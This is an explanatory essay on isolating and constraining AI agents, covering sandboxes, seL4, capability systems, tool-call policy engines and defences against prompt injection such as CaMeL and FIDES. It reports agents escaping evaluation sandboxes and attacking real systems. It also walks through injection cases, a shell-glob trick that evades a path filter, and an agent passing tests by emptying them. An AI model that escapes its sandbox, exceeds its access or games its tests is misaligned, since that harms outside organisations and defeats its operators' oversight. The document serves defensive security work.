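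Removing the network entirely gives stronger isolation than filtering it, because a filter can misinterpret names, addresses or encrypted requests, whereas a virtual machine without a network card has no such traffic. The operator still has to check that the connection is absent. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. As Willison recounts, a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection on, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. To catch this kind of mistake, a short program can try to connect to several outside addresses from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds.

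Even without a network, the repaired code has to leave the sandbox, and whoever runs it later gives it new rights.

### Layers that do not share a flaw

Designers often put one boundary inside another, in the hope that an attacker will have to break both. Suppose each layer has a chance of failing for reasons of its own, *p* for one and *q* for the other, and a single shared flaw opens both with probability *c*. If these events are otherwise independent, the chance that both layers fail is

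*c* + (1 − *c*)*pq*.

With *p* = *q* = 0.01 and no shared flaw, the chance that both layers fail is 1 in 10,000. A shared flaw with a probability of just 0.001 raises it to about 11 in 10,000, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real sandbox, but the calculation shows why removing a common dependency helps more than adding a third layer of the same kind.

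Two nested containers on one machine share the host's kernel, so a single kernel bug may let an agent escape both. Landlock and seccomp also run in that kernel, although seccomp can keep a program from reaching some of the faulty code. Running gVisor inside a virtual machine is a better combination because gVisor's Sentry and the virtual machine monitor are different programs. An administrator password that works on both layers would remove this advantage.

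In Claude Cowork's original design, two of the six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's kernel. Anthropic says these two would still hold if an agent became administrator inside the machine. The other four depend on that kernel, so an agent that controlled it could switch them off. The two outer mechanisms are therefore the ones to count when assessing a design like this.

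One lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is that security controls should be independent of one another in prevention, detection and mitigation. The company has since added network controls intended to stop a single compromised workload or supporting service from opening a route to the internet on its own, as the package service did.

### Patching and alarms

A published flaw is easier to exploit than an unknown one because attackers can learn roughly where to look from the notice announcing the fix. Green reports that when OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it left a weeks-old, publicly listed flaw in the underlying Linux kernel. Rebuilding a machine removes whatever an intruder left there, but intruders can again exploit any flaw the new copy inherits. The agents regained internet access on the day the rebuilt service was ready.

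Sandboxes that last for a single task make patching easier, since each new one can start from a current image without interrupting a running job. The host's kernel, the virtual machine monitor and the shared services last much longer and need their own patching schedule. Patching doesn't fix flaws that no defender has found, and the agents exploited several of those. But defenders can also use AI to find such flaws. In an earlier post, *Everything is about to "go dark"*, Green describes developers using it to find and repair decades' worth of bugs, with a large backlog but real progress. Old and widely used components will probably benefit first, while a company's home-made proxy will benefit only if the company examines it in the same way.

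OpenAI already had software that scans a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made it.

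An alarm is also only useful if someone acts on it. People at OpenAI saw the warning signs in late May, but the activity continued until July. The company is now writing clearer rules about who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to monitoring, because responders stop the activity when they are unsure. Thirty minutes is roughly the right limit for this incident, in which agents took about a day to go from finding exposed credentials to running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Stopping a faster attack would require the automatic shutdown that OpenAI says it is working towards.

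The most dependable alarms are for events that should never happen. A sandbox without network access should make no outgoing connections, so a single attempt justifies pausing the agent, and software outside the sandbox can detect the attempt without reading the model's reasoning. When an agent makes thousands of legitimate connections, the operator can learn almost nothing from a single attempt.

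### What the seL4 proofs establish

All these measures depend on a kernel or a virtual machine monitor that might be faulty. Anderson wanted a security mechanism small enough to analyze completely, and the kernel seL4 comes closer to this than any mainstream operating system. It is a microkernel that manages memory, threads, messages between processes and the capabilities that control access to them. Drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary processes. The version described in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) had about 8,700 lines of C, while Linux has tens of millions.

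Klein and colleagues wrote a mathematical specification of what each kernel operation may do. They then used a program that checks every step of a proof to prove that the C code never does anything else. The method, called refinement, pairs each state of the running code with a state in the specification. The proof shows that whenever the code moves from one state to the next, the specification allows a move between the paired states. By induction, the specification permits every sequence of steps the code can take. A program therefore cannot make the kernel overflow a buffer or crash, whatever system calls it makes and in whatever order. Testing cannot establish this because it covers only the cases somebody tried.

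A later proof established integrity, meaning that a process can change only what its capabilities allow. Another established confidentiality, meaning that a process in a suitably configured system cannot learn information it has no right to receive. A third extended the guarantee from the C code to the compiled program for particular processors, so the guarantee there no longer depends on a correct compiler.

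The proofs assume that the processor behaves as its model describes and that the startup code and some short passages of assembly language are correct. They also assume that devices that can write directly to memory are switched off or restricted by other hardware. The original proofs cover only a kernel running on a single processor core, and the confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, in which a process infers a secret from how long an operation takes. An attacker who breaks one of these assumptions may still get the data, even though the theorem remains valid.

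The greater limitation for agents is how much software seL4 leaves out. A coding agent needs a shell, a package manager and a test runner, most of which expect Linux. Linux can run in a virtual machine on top of seL4, with the virtual machine monitor running as an ordinary process. A developer could give the agent one such machine and put the credential broker and the cloud key in another. The proofs then guarantee that the agent's machine can't read the broker's memory without a capability for it. But the agent has to send requests to the broker, and the proofs don't cover the code that interprets them. A flaw in that code may let the agent use everything the broker holds, even though the kernel works exactly as specified.

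OpenAI's package service would have had the same flaws and internet connection if it had run on seL4, a verified kernel. The kernel could have limited what the agents reached from the service, but only if the service had started with few capabilities.

Verifying more of this software used to take too much work. The first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. The effort required is likely to fall steeply. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Brokers and proxies are obvious candidates for verification because they are fairly small and hold a great deal of authority. But they are harder to specify than Fermat's theorem, which can be stated in one line. A proof about a broker needs a precise statement of which requests it should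 allow, and those requests change with each task the agent is given.

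## How does capability-based access control limit tool calls?

A sandbox sets one boundary for a whole process, but an agent may need different rights for each tool call. Capabilities are an old way to grant rights for one resource and one kind of use at a time.

### Unforgeable references

Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term *capability* in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a paper about how several programs could share a computer. In their design, every computation has a list of capabilities. The supervisor (now usually called the kernel) keeps this list where the program cannot write to it. Each entry identifies an object, such as a segment of memory, and its permitted uses, such as reading or executing. The program refers to an entry by its position in the list. If the list has five entries and the program asks for the seventh, the request fails.

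A program can't reach an object outside its capability list by making up a number. File paths don't provide this protection, because any program can produce the text `/home/dev/.aws/credentials`. The file descriptors described earlier are close to capabilities, since each is a number that points into a table in the kernel. But an ordinary Unix process gets most of its descriptors by opening paths with its user's permissions.

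A capability can also be an unguessable string. For example, an edit link to an online document both identifies the document and grants the right to change it. Anyone who sees the link can use it, which is a serious weakness for an agent because its context consists of text that may leak.

### Attenuation, delegation and revocation

A capability can be written as a pair (*r*, *R*), where *r* is a set of resources and *R* a set of rights over them. Its holder can derive a weaker capability (*r*′, *R*′), with *r*′ ⊆ *r* and *R*′ ⊆ *R* (attenuation), and pass it to another program (delegation). No program in a chain of these delegations gains a right that the first holder lacked.

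The object-capability model applies this idea inside a programming language, where a reference to an object serves as the capability. Mark Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) gives the standard account. One object can affect another only by calling it through a reference, which it can obtain in four ways: it had the reference at the start, it created the other object, its own creator supplied the reference, or an object that already held the reference passed it on. Code can't use global file names to get around this rule, so a reviewer can follow the references to bound what a piece of code might affect.

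In this model, a small wrapper program can attenuate a capability by holding the real reference and forwarding only some calls, such as payments below a certain amount. The rights can therefore depend on any condition a program can check.

Revocation is harder, because copies of a capability may have spread by the time its owner wants to revoke it. In 1974, David Redell proposed handing out a reference to a forwarder instead of the resource itself. When the owner switches off the forwarder, everyone who received access through it loses it at once. The owner has to set up the forwarder before delegating access.

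### Capsicum and CHERI

Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues presented in 2010, added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix system. After a process calls `cap_enter`, it can no longer open files by absolute path, refer to other processes by number or connect to new network addresses. It keeps the descriptors it already holds, each with a list of rights that the process can shorten but not extend. A decompression program can open its input for reading and its output for writing, then call `cap_enter` before processing the data. If a malicious archive takes over the program, the attacker can access only those two files.

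Adapting the Chromium browser took about 100 lines of code. But a program that opens files by name partway through its work fails in this mode until someone changes it, and a coding agent uses dozens of such programs.

CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, puts capabilities in the processor. It replaces a 64-bit pointer, which holds a memory address, with a 128-bit value that also contains bounds and permissions. A hidden tag bit marks the value as valid. Instructions can shrink the bounds or drop permissions but cannot reverse either step, and overwriting the value with ordinary data clears the tag. The processor therefore blocks a write past the end of a buffer. Arm released a prototype called Morello in 2022. CHERI controls access to memory, not actions such as sending an email or deploying software, so its use with agents would probably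 be to make sandbox and broker code harder to exploit.

### Can a model that holds capabilities still be confused?

Hardy's compiler went wrong because a user named a file and the compiler used its own permission to write to it. With a capability, the user would have had to supply both the file's name and the permission to write to it.

An agent's harness could work the same way, keeping a table of capabilities outside the model. The model would refer to entries by labels such as `project` or `issue`. Text planted in a web page could make the model write any label, but it could not add an entry to the table.

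This limits the damage but only partly solves Hardy's problem. The stranger who wrote the bug report supplies text, not a capability. But if the table also contains an entry for deploying programs, the model may pick that entry at the stranger's request. The stranger has then supplied the name and the agent has supplied the right, a combination that capabilities were supposed to rule out. The practical remedy is to keep the table very small whenever the agent reads text from strangers, for example by giving the reading to a sub-agent with its own table.

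### A policy for the failing test

Most agent systems have no capability table. They check each tool call against a policy, which one can define as a function

π(*t*, *a*, *h*) ∈ {allow, refuse, ask},

where *t* is the tool, *a* its arguments and *h* the history of earlier calls and their results. "Ask" refers the decision to a person. For the developer whose agent repairs a failing test and then deploys the fix, the policy might look like this, with the first matching line deciding:

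```
read_file(path)         allow   if path is inside /home/dev/app
write_file(path, text)  ask     if path is inside /home/dev/app/tests
                        allow   if path is elsewhere inside /home/dev/app
run_tests()             allow
read_issue(url)         allow   if url is on the project's bug tracker
post_comment(url, text) ask     if url is on the project's bug tracker
deploy(program)         allow   if program is "dates-app" and the tests
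                                have passed since the last write_file
any other call          refuse
```

Only the rule for `deploy` uses the history. The developer has to approve changes to the tests because an agent could otherwise make them pass by emptying them. If the stranger's paragraph leads the model to request the cloud key file, the harness blocks the request because no rule allows it.

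Suppose the harness also supports capabilities, and the main agent delegates the bug report to a sub-agent. The main agent derives *c*₁, which allows reading this one report, from its right to read and comment on the whole bug tracker. It derives *c*₂, which allows reading the `tests` directory, from its right to read and write the project.

| Call | Main agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Allowed | Works, through *c*₁ |
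| Read `tests/test_dates.py` | Allowed | Works, through *c*₂ |
| Read `dates.py` | Allowed | Fails, outside the directory in *c*₂ |
| Write `tests/test_dates.py` | Developer decides | Fails, *c*₂ has no right to write |
| Comment on the report | Developer decides | Fails, *c*₁ only allows reading |
| Deploy `dates-app` | Allowed once the tests pass | Fails, no capability |
| Read the cloud key | Refused | Fails, no capability |

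In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, by contrast, a sub-agent had the same write access as its parent. In this example, the harness deletes both entries when the sub-agent finishes, which revokes its access. The sub-agent's summary may still repeat the stranger's instructions to the main agent, and limits on tools don't prevent this.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a policy check between an agent and its tools. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as a fixed recipient or a file name that matches a pattern. Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A blocked call normally returns an error message that explains the refusal, so the agent can try something else.

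A language model writes the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, another revision limits posting to that name. One of the emails the agent then reads contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, and the revising model might be fooled into permitting that too.

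Progent guards against this by comparing the old and new policies before the new one takes effect. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A revision from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and otherwise an expansion. A revision that removes ten tools and adds one is therefore an expansion.

An argument can be any string, so these sets are too large to list. Progent instead writes a logical formula Φ for each tool. Φ is true of the arguments *v* if no forbidding rule matches them and at least one allowing rule does. Progent then uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for arguments where Φ is true under the revised policy *P*′ and false under the current policy *P*. If no tool has such arguments, the revision is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. An expansion needs approval, either from a person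 or from a rule written beforehand. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

The Progent paper tests the system on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer. AgentDojo contains everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, with attackers' instructions planted in the tools' outputs. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates.

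| Benchmark | Policy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy, never revised | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Revised, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Revised, a person reviews expansions | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Revised, every expansion approved | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agent went on completing about as many ordinary tasks as before, but they show this only in charts.

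The best-known results, 1.0% and 3.9%, come from runs that approved every expansion automatically, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdict therefore had no effect in those runs, so the low rates show that GPT-4o wrote good policies but do not test monotonic confinement. The 0% result depends partly on the researchers' assumption that a reviewer would never approve unrestricted payments or an attacker's address. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, which is a more useful figure for judging the burden on users.

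Most of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the more general criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

### AgentSpec

The policy language of Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, has the opposite default. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In this language, the condition on deployment in the running example becomes:

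```
rule @check_deploy
trigger deploy
check !tests_passed_since_last_edit
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and a programmer writes the code that checks the condition. Formally, Wang and colleagues judge safety from the agent's whole path so far and its next action, so a condition may depend on history. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, run another action first, or have the model examine its own plan. The last option puts the model back into the trusted computing base.

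An action that triggers no rule goes ahead. Progent follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, and AgentSpec does not.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on code-writing agents, household robots and self-driving cars. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of prompts that cover 25 kinds of vulnerability in eight domains. It also eliminated the hazardous actions in ten categories of robot task and kept the cars within the law in every scenario tested, with delays measured in milliseconds.

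Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did worse. They caught 87.26% of the risky code and stopped the cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. For the robots, their recall was 70.96%, so they missed about three in ten hazards. Their precision was 95.56%, so roughly one in 22 interventions targeted a harmless action, which gives some idea of how much the rules disrupt ordinary work. These tests mostly involve agents that do something dangerous on request or by mistake, while Progent's figures come from tests with planted instructions, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

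Progent and AgentSpec check tool calls against rules rather than using true capabilities. The model names a tool and its arguments as text, software compares the text with the rules, and the agent holds nothing that it could narrow and pass on. With several agents, Progent's user can apply one policy to the whole group or maintain a separate one for each agent. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds a runtime on capabilities, which can expire. An agent can narrow a capability when delegating it but can never widen it. The advantages of rules are that they all sit in one place, where an administrator can read and change them, and that developers can add them to an existing agent without rebuilding it.

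### When permitted actions combine into a harmful one

An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file and to send email. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, points out that the two actions together can leak data, even though each satisfies the policy.

More careful rules about single calls cannot fully solve this. A policy that ignores history allows a sequence of calls exactly when it allows each call on its own. If it allows both reading the secret and sending the message, it allows them in either order. The only remedies are to forbid one of the calls or restrict it, for example to certain recipients. The same limit applies when an agent holds a capability for each call.

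A system can divide the rights between agents so that the one that reads secrets cannot send anything. *Sandlock* does this for processes by confining each stage separately. Alternatively, the policy can withdraw an agent's right to send once it has read something confidential.

Amazon Web Services released a tool of the second kind in October 2026. According to *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026), it is a developer preview that so far runs only on Macs with Apple processors. Apple's Seatbelt confines the agent. Its shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic leave through four checkpoints, which share a history and apply the same policy, blocking anything that no rule permits. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it.

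Other rules can allow the agent to publish code only after the tests pass, or limit it to three Slack messages in ten minutes. A fourth message in that time fails with an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can wait and try again. Zorz gives no figures for attacks stopped or tasks completed, so there is no way yet to compare Strands Box with Progent on results.

### Writing rules about the past

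Strands Box uses Dogwood, a policy language that AWS published earlier in 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar, an AWS language in which a decision depends only on the current request. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood rules can also depend on whether something happened within a given period, how often it happened, how many different values it involved, or what the amounts add up to. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same number of shares of that stock within the past hour.

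Such rules are easy to get subtly wrong. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 transfer limit requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is zero at each check, so it allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. Adding up requested transfers instead would make the rule refuse the third.

Another of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the last hour. This helps against planted text if the agent can look up only its user's own accounts. Otherwise, an attacker can include an instruction to look up the destination account first.

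The history also has to be complete. In AgentCore, AWS's hosted service for agents, the caller chooses the session identifier, and every new session starts with an empty history. A caller who can keep opening sessions can therefore get around a limit of ten calls per session. In Strands Box, the developer can grant the agent direct access to some files. The operating system then handles reads of those files, and the policy engine has no record of them. If the developer grants direct access to the whole project and the project contains customer data, reading that data will not trigger the rule on web requests.

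Dogwood's rules also take more computation to evaluate as the history grows, and Cedar's tools for analysing a set of policies in advance do not work on them. This matters because Progent's most interesting guarantee comes from this kind of analysis.

Even a correct rule with a full history of events doesn't track what happened to the data. After the agent reads one customer file, the rule blocks every web request, including the download of a harmless library, so some legitimate tasks fail. The rule also doesn't stop the agent from sending out secrets from a file that nobody marked as sensitive. Errico also proposes comparing each action with the user's request and postponing it if the context is unclear. But that comparison requires interpreting the user's English, which fixed rules do badly.

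### Why a shell tool defeats these rules

The policies above work because a tool's arguments have a known meaning, such as a path, a recipient or an amount. But a shell tool's only argument is a program. According to the documentation of Strands Agents, AWS's open-source agent toolkit, an agent that can run the download command `curl` can also read cloud credentials and overwrite files.

If the developer adds a shell tool and a rule that refuses every command containing `.aws`, the command `cat ~/.a?s/cred*` still passes the check, and the shell then expands the pattern into the path of the key file. A script could also assemble the path from pieces. A longer list of forbidden strings only helps against tricks someone has thought of, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will open a given file.

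Allowing only a few exact commands is better, but the test runner would have to be one of them, and it runs whatever code is in the project. The policy for the failing test has the same weakness, even though it includes no shell tool. It lets the agent write to `dates.py` and run the tests, and these two permitted calls can again do harm in combination. If the agent adds a line to `dates.py` that reads the cloud key and sends it away, the next test run executes that line with the developer's full rights.

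The process that runs the tests therefore needs its own sandbox. Under the bubblewrap policy given earlier, the added line has no access to a key file or a network connection, however the code is written. The sandbox cannot check whether the agent is deploying the right program or writing to the right person, but the policy on tool calls can. Progent's proxy mode, which lets users add Progent to an agent without changing the agent's code, has a similar gap because it checks calls to outside tool servers but not to tools built into the agent. In coding agents, the shell is usually built in.

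AWS has also tried replacing the shell. Strands Shell provides `grep`, `curl` and dozens of other familiar commands inside a single process, without starting other programs. It can access only the files and addresses that the developer has declared. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex, which runs scripts in a language with no built-in access to the system and checks each operation a script requests against a Cedar policy. Both come close to the object-capability model because code can reach only what its host supplies. A policy can then govern individual file reads instead of a line of shell code.

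A shell that starts no other programs presumably cannot run the project's compiler or its usual test runner, so the developer would still need a confined process for those. Interpreters also add complex code to the trusted computing base. AWS wrote the new code in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and tested it heavily. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design of Strands Box, still warns that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

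## How can untrusted data be kept from steering the agent?

A permission rule checks which tool the model requested and with what arguments, but not what led the model to request it. The developer may want only a repair, but the stranger's bug report could get the model to deploy `dates-app`. The policy for the failing test would still allow that call once the tests have passed.

To block a tool call prompted by untrusted text, software must determine whose text influenced the model's choice. It can't do this in an ordinary agent, because trusted and untrusted text, such as a developer's request and a stranger's bug report, share one prompt. A system can keep untrusted text out of the context in which the model chooses actions, or it can record which values came from untrusted sources and check that record before each call. Most recent designs do both.

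### One model to plan and another to read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, runs both models and carries values between them. If the developer asks for a summary of the bug report, the pattern works like this:

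1. The privileged model requests the report. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1` and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model returns a summary, which the controller stores as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the developer reads it.

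The planted paragraph may take over the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, and the privileged model never reads that text. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "bug" or "feature request". The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection also fails if a developer carelessly adds even one feature that passes untrusted text to the privileged model. A summary containing an attacker's text could also persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

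Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. If an attacker has written in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there, even though the assistant has followed its planned steps exactly.

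### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Google DeepMind's answer was CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The planner, a privileged model, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, including the format of each tool's results. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable. The planner never sees the contents.
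3. Where a step requires understanding untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model and stores its answer in another variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values went into it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

CaMeL stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". A capability in CaMeL is a tag on a value that records the value's source and who may read it, whereas in the older literature a capability is an unforgeable reference.

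Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix the reported bug, run the tests and deploy the program if they pass. The planner might write:

```
report = read_issue("https://bugs.example.org/812")
source = read_file("/home/dev/app/dates.py")
fixed  = ask_quarantined("Correct the bug in the report.",
                         report, source)
write_file("/home/dev/app/dates.py", fixed)
result = run_tests()
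if result.passed:
    deploy("dates-app")
```

The stranger's paragraph about the cloud key arrives in `report` after the planner has finished. The quarantined model reads it when the third statement runs. Even if it tries to follow the paragraph's instructions, it can only return text, which the interpreter stores in `fixed`. No line of the program opens the key file, and the paragraph cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the actions in a plan that depends on trusted information alone.

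The paragraph can still put hostile code into `fixed`, so the tests still need their own sandbox. The interpreter records that `fixed` came partly from a stranger, so a policy could let the program save the file but require the developer's approval before deploying it. For this to work, the record must stay attached to the text when it is saved to the file, because the call to `deploy` contains only the program's name.

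### Labels and the rule for a call

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, which labels data and checks the labels before the data can influence an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with access control, which it compares to a gate that either opens or stays shut, whereas information-flow control follows data over many steps.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels. Its integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and its confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). Each pair has an order, written

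T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H,

in which data may move from left to right but not back. Trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable, and public data may go where secrets are kept. A set of labels ordered in this way is a lattice. When a program combines two values, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, an operation written ⊔. Private source code combined with a public bug report gives

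(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H),

so `fixed` is both untrusted and secret.

Now let *i* be the integrity and *c* the confidentiality of a value. Suppose the model requests a call to tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. If the call is consequential, it may proceed only if

*i*(*f*) ⊔ *i*(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *i*(*a*ₙ) = T.

If it sends data over a channel *k*, then every argument *a*ⱼ that it sends must also satisfy

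*c*(*a*ⱼ) ⊑ *c*(*k*),

where *c*(*k*) is L if outsiders can read the channel. The term *i*(*f*) is the integrity of the context in which the model chose the call. It supplies what a permission rule lacks, because a call that the model chose after reading a stranger's text has *i*(*f*) = U even if all its arguments are harmless.

The table applies the two conditions to the developer's program and to two comments that the planner might add. It assumes that labels follow data into files.

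| Call | Data it uses | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| `write_file(path, fixed)` | Untrusted, secret | Exempt, if the policy treats edits to the project as inconsequential | Passes, since the project is private |
| `deploy("dates-app")` | Untrusted, secret | Fails, since the program now contains `fixed` | Passes, if outsiders cannot read the deployed code |
| `post_comment(url, fixed)` | Untrusted, secret | Fails | Fails, since anyone can read the tracker |
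| `post_comment(url, "Fixed, thanks.")` | Trusted, public | Passes | Passes |

Real systems often need more than two levels. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read a value, and when two values are combined, only people in both sets may read the result. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a text that draws on both.

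### FIDES

The simplest way to use these labels is to give an agent's whole context one label. Once the agent reads the bug report, the context becomes untrusted and the agent loses every consequential tool. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to avoid this. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns a value with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores the value in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner still sees the rest of the result, such as the date of an email whose body FIDES has hidden.

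The planner can pass a variable to a later tool or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also inspect the variable directly, but this raises the label of the context and may rule out later tool calls. FIDES can reduce this problem by limiting the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to flip the answer but cannot fit an instruction into it, so a policy may accept it as harmless.

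Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks also used for Progent. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Label policy | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary | On | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
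| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy check alone stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Hidden variables mainly help the agent complete more tasks with the check on, where FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent, and 16 more with o1, a stronger reasoning model from 2024. It still completed far fewer banking and Slack tasks than an unprotected agent.

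The zeros depend partly on how the researchers set up the test. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could come from, whereas a company labelling its own data would have to guess where those places are. AgentDojo's scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the policy on, but the researchers excluded them after inspection. In such cases, the policy had blocked the call or permitted the action, or the attack had only changed some text.

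*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the two-model pattern further. A sub-agent that has read untrusted text may still call tools, because the labels determine which calls remain safe. For example, a sub-agent reading the bug report could look through the project's files but would not be allowed to deploy anything.

### IsolateGPT: one model for each application

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) isolates whole applications instead of labelling individual values. It considers assistants that load several companies' apps into one context, where each app's description can influence how the model uses the others. In one demonstration, a user compares fares from two ride-hailing apps, and one app's instructions make the model add $10 to the other's fare. In another, neither app is malicious. The user has installed one app for writing fiction and one for diagnosing symptoms,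 and the model mixes fiction into its answer to a question about fatigue.

IsolateGPT runs each app in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. A central hub selects the apps needed for each user request. If one app needs to use another, ordinary code passes a message in a declared format through the hub, normally after the user consents. The hub has already made a plan from the user's request, so it can warn the user when an app makes an unexpected request.

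Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always carried a warning. The study did not measure what users would click, so the success rate with IsolateGPT could be anywhere from zero to 7.6%. For about three quarters of ordinary queries, IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time.

IsolateGPT limits how far the damage from an injection spreads, but it is not designed to stop the injection from taking over the app that reads it. A hostile email could control the email app and use whatever rights that app has. CaMeL is designed to prevent untrusted text from determining any of the agent's actions.

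### Why protected agents can form an unprotected group

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but when one agent calls another, the caller takes the place of the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator divides up the work, a database agent runs queries, and a notification agent sends emails and Slack messages. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

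The database agent fetches the records into a variable, so the instruction planted in them never reaches its planner or the orchestrator's. The orchestrator's program has a quarantined model summarise the records, then inserts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent receives that whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner therefore receives the planted instruction and writes a program with an extra line that emails the data to the attacker.

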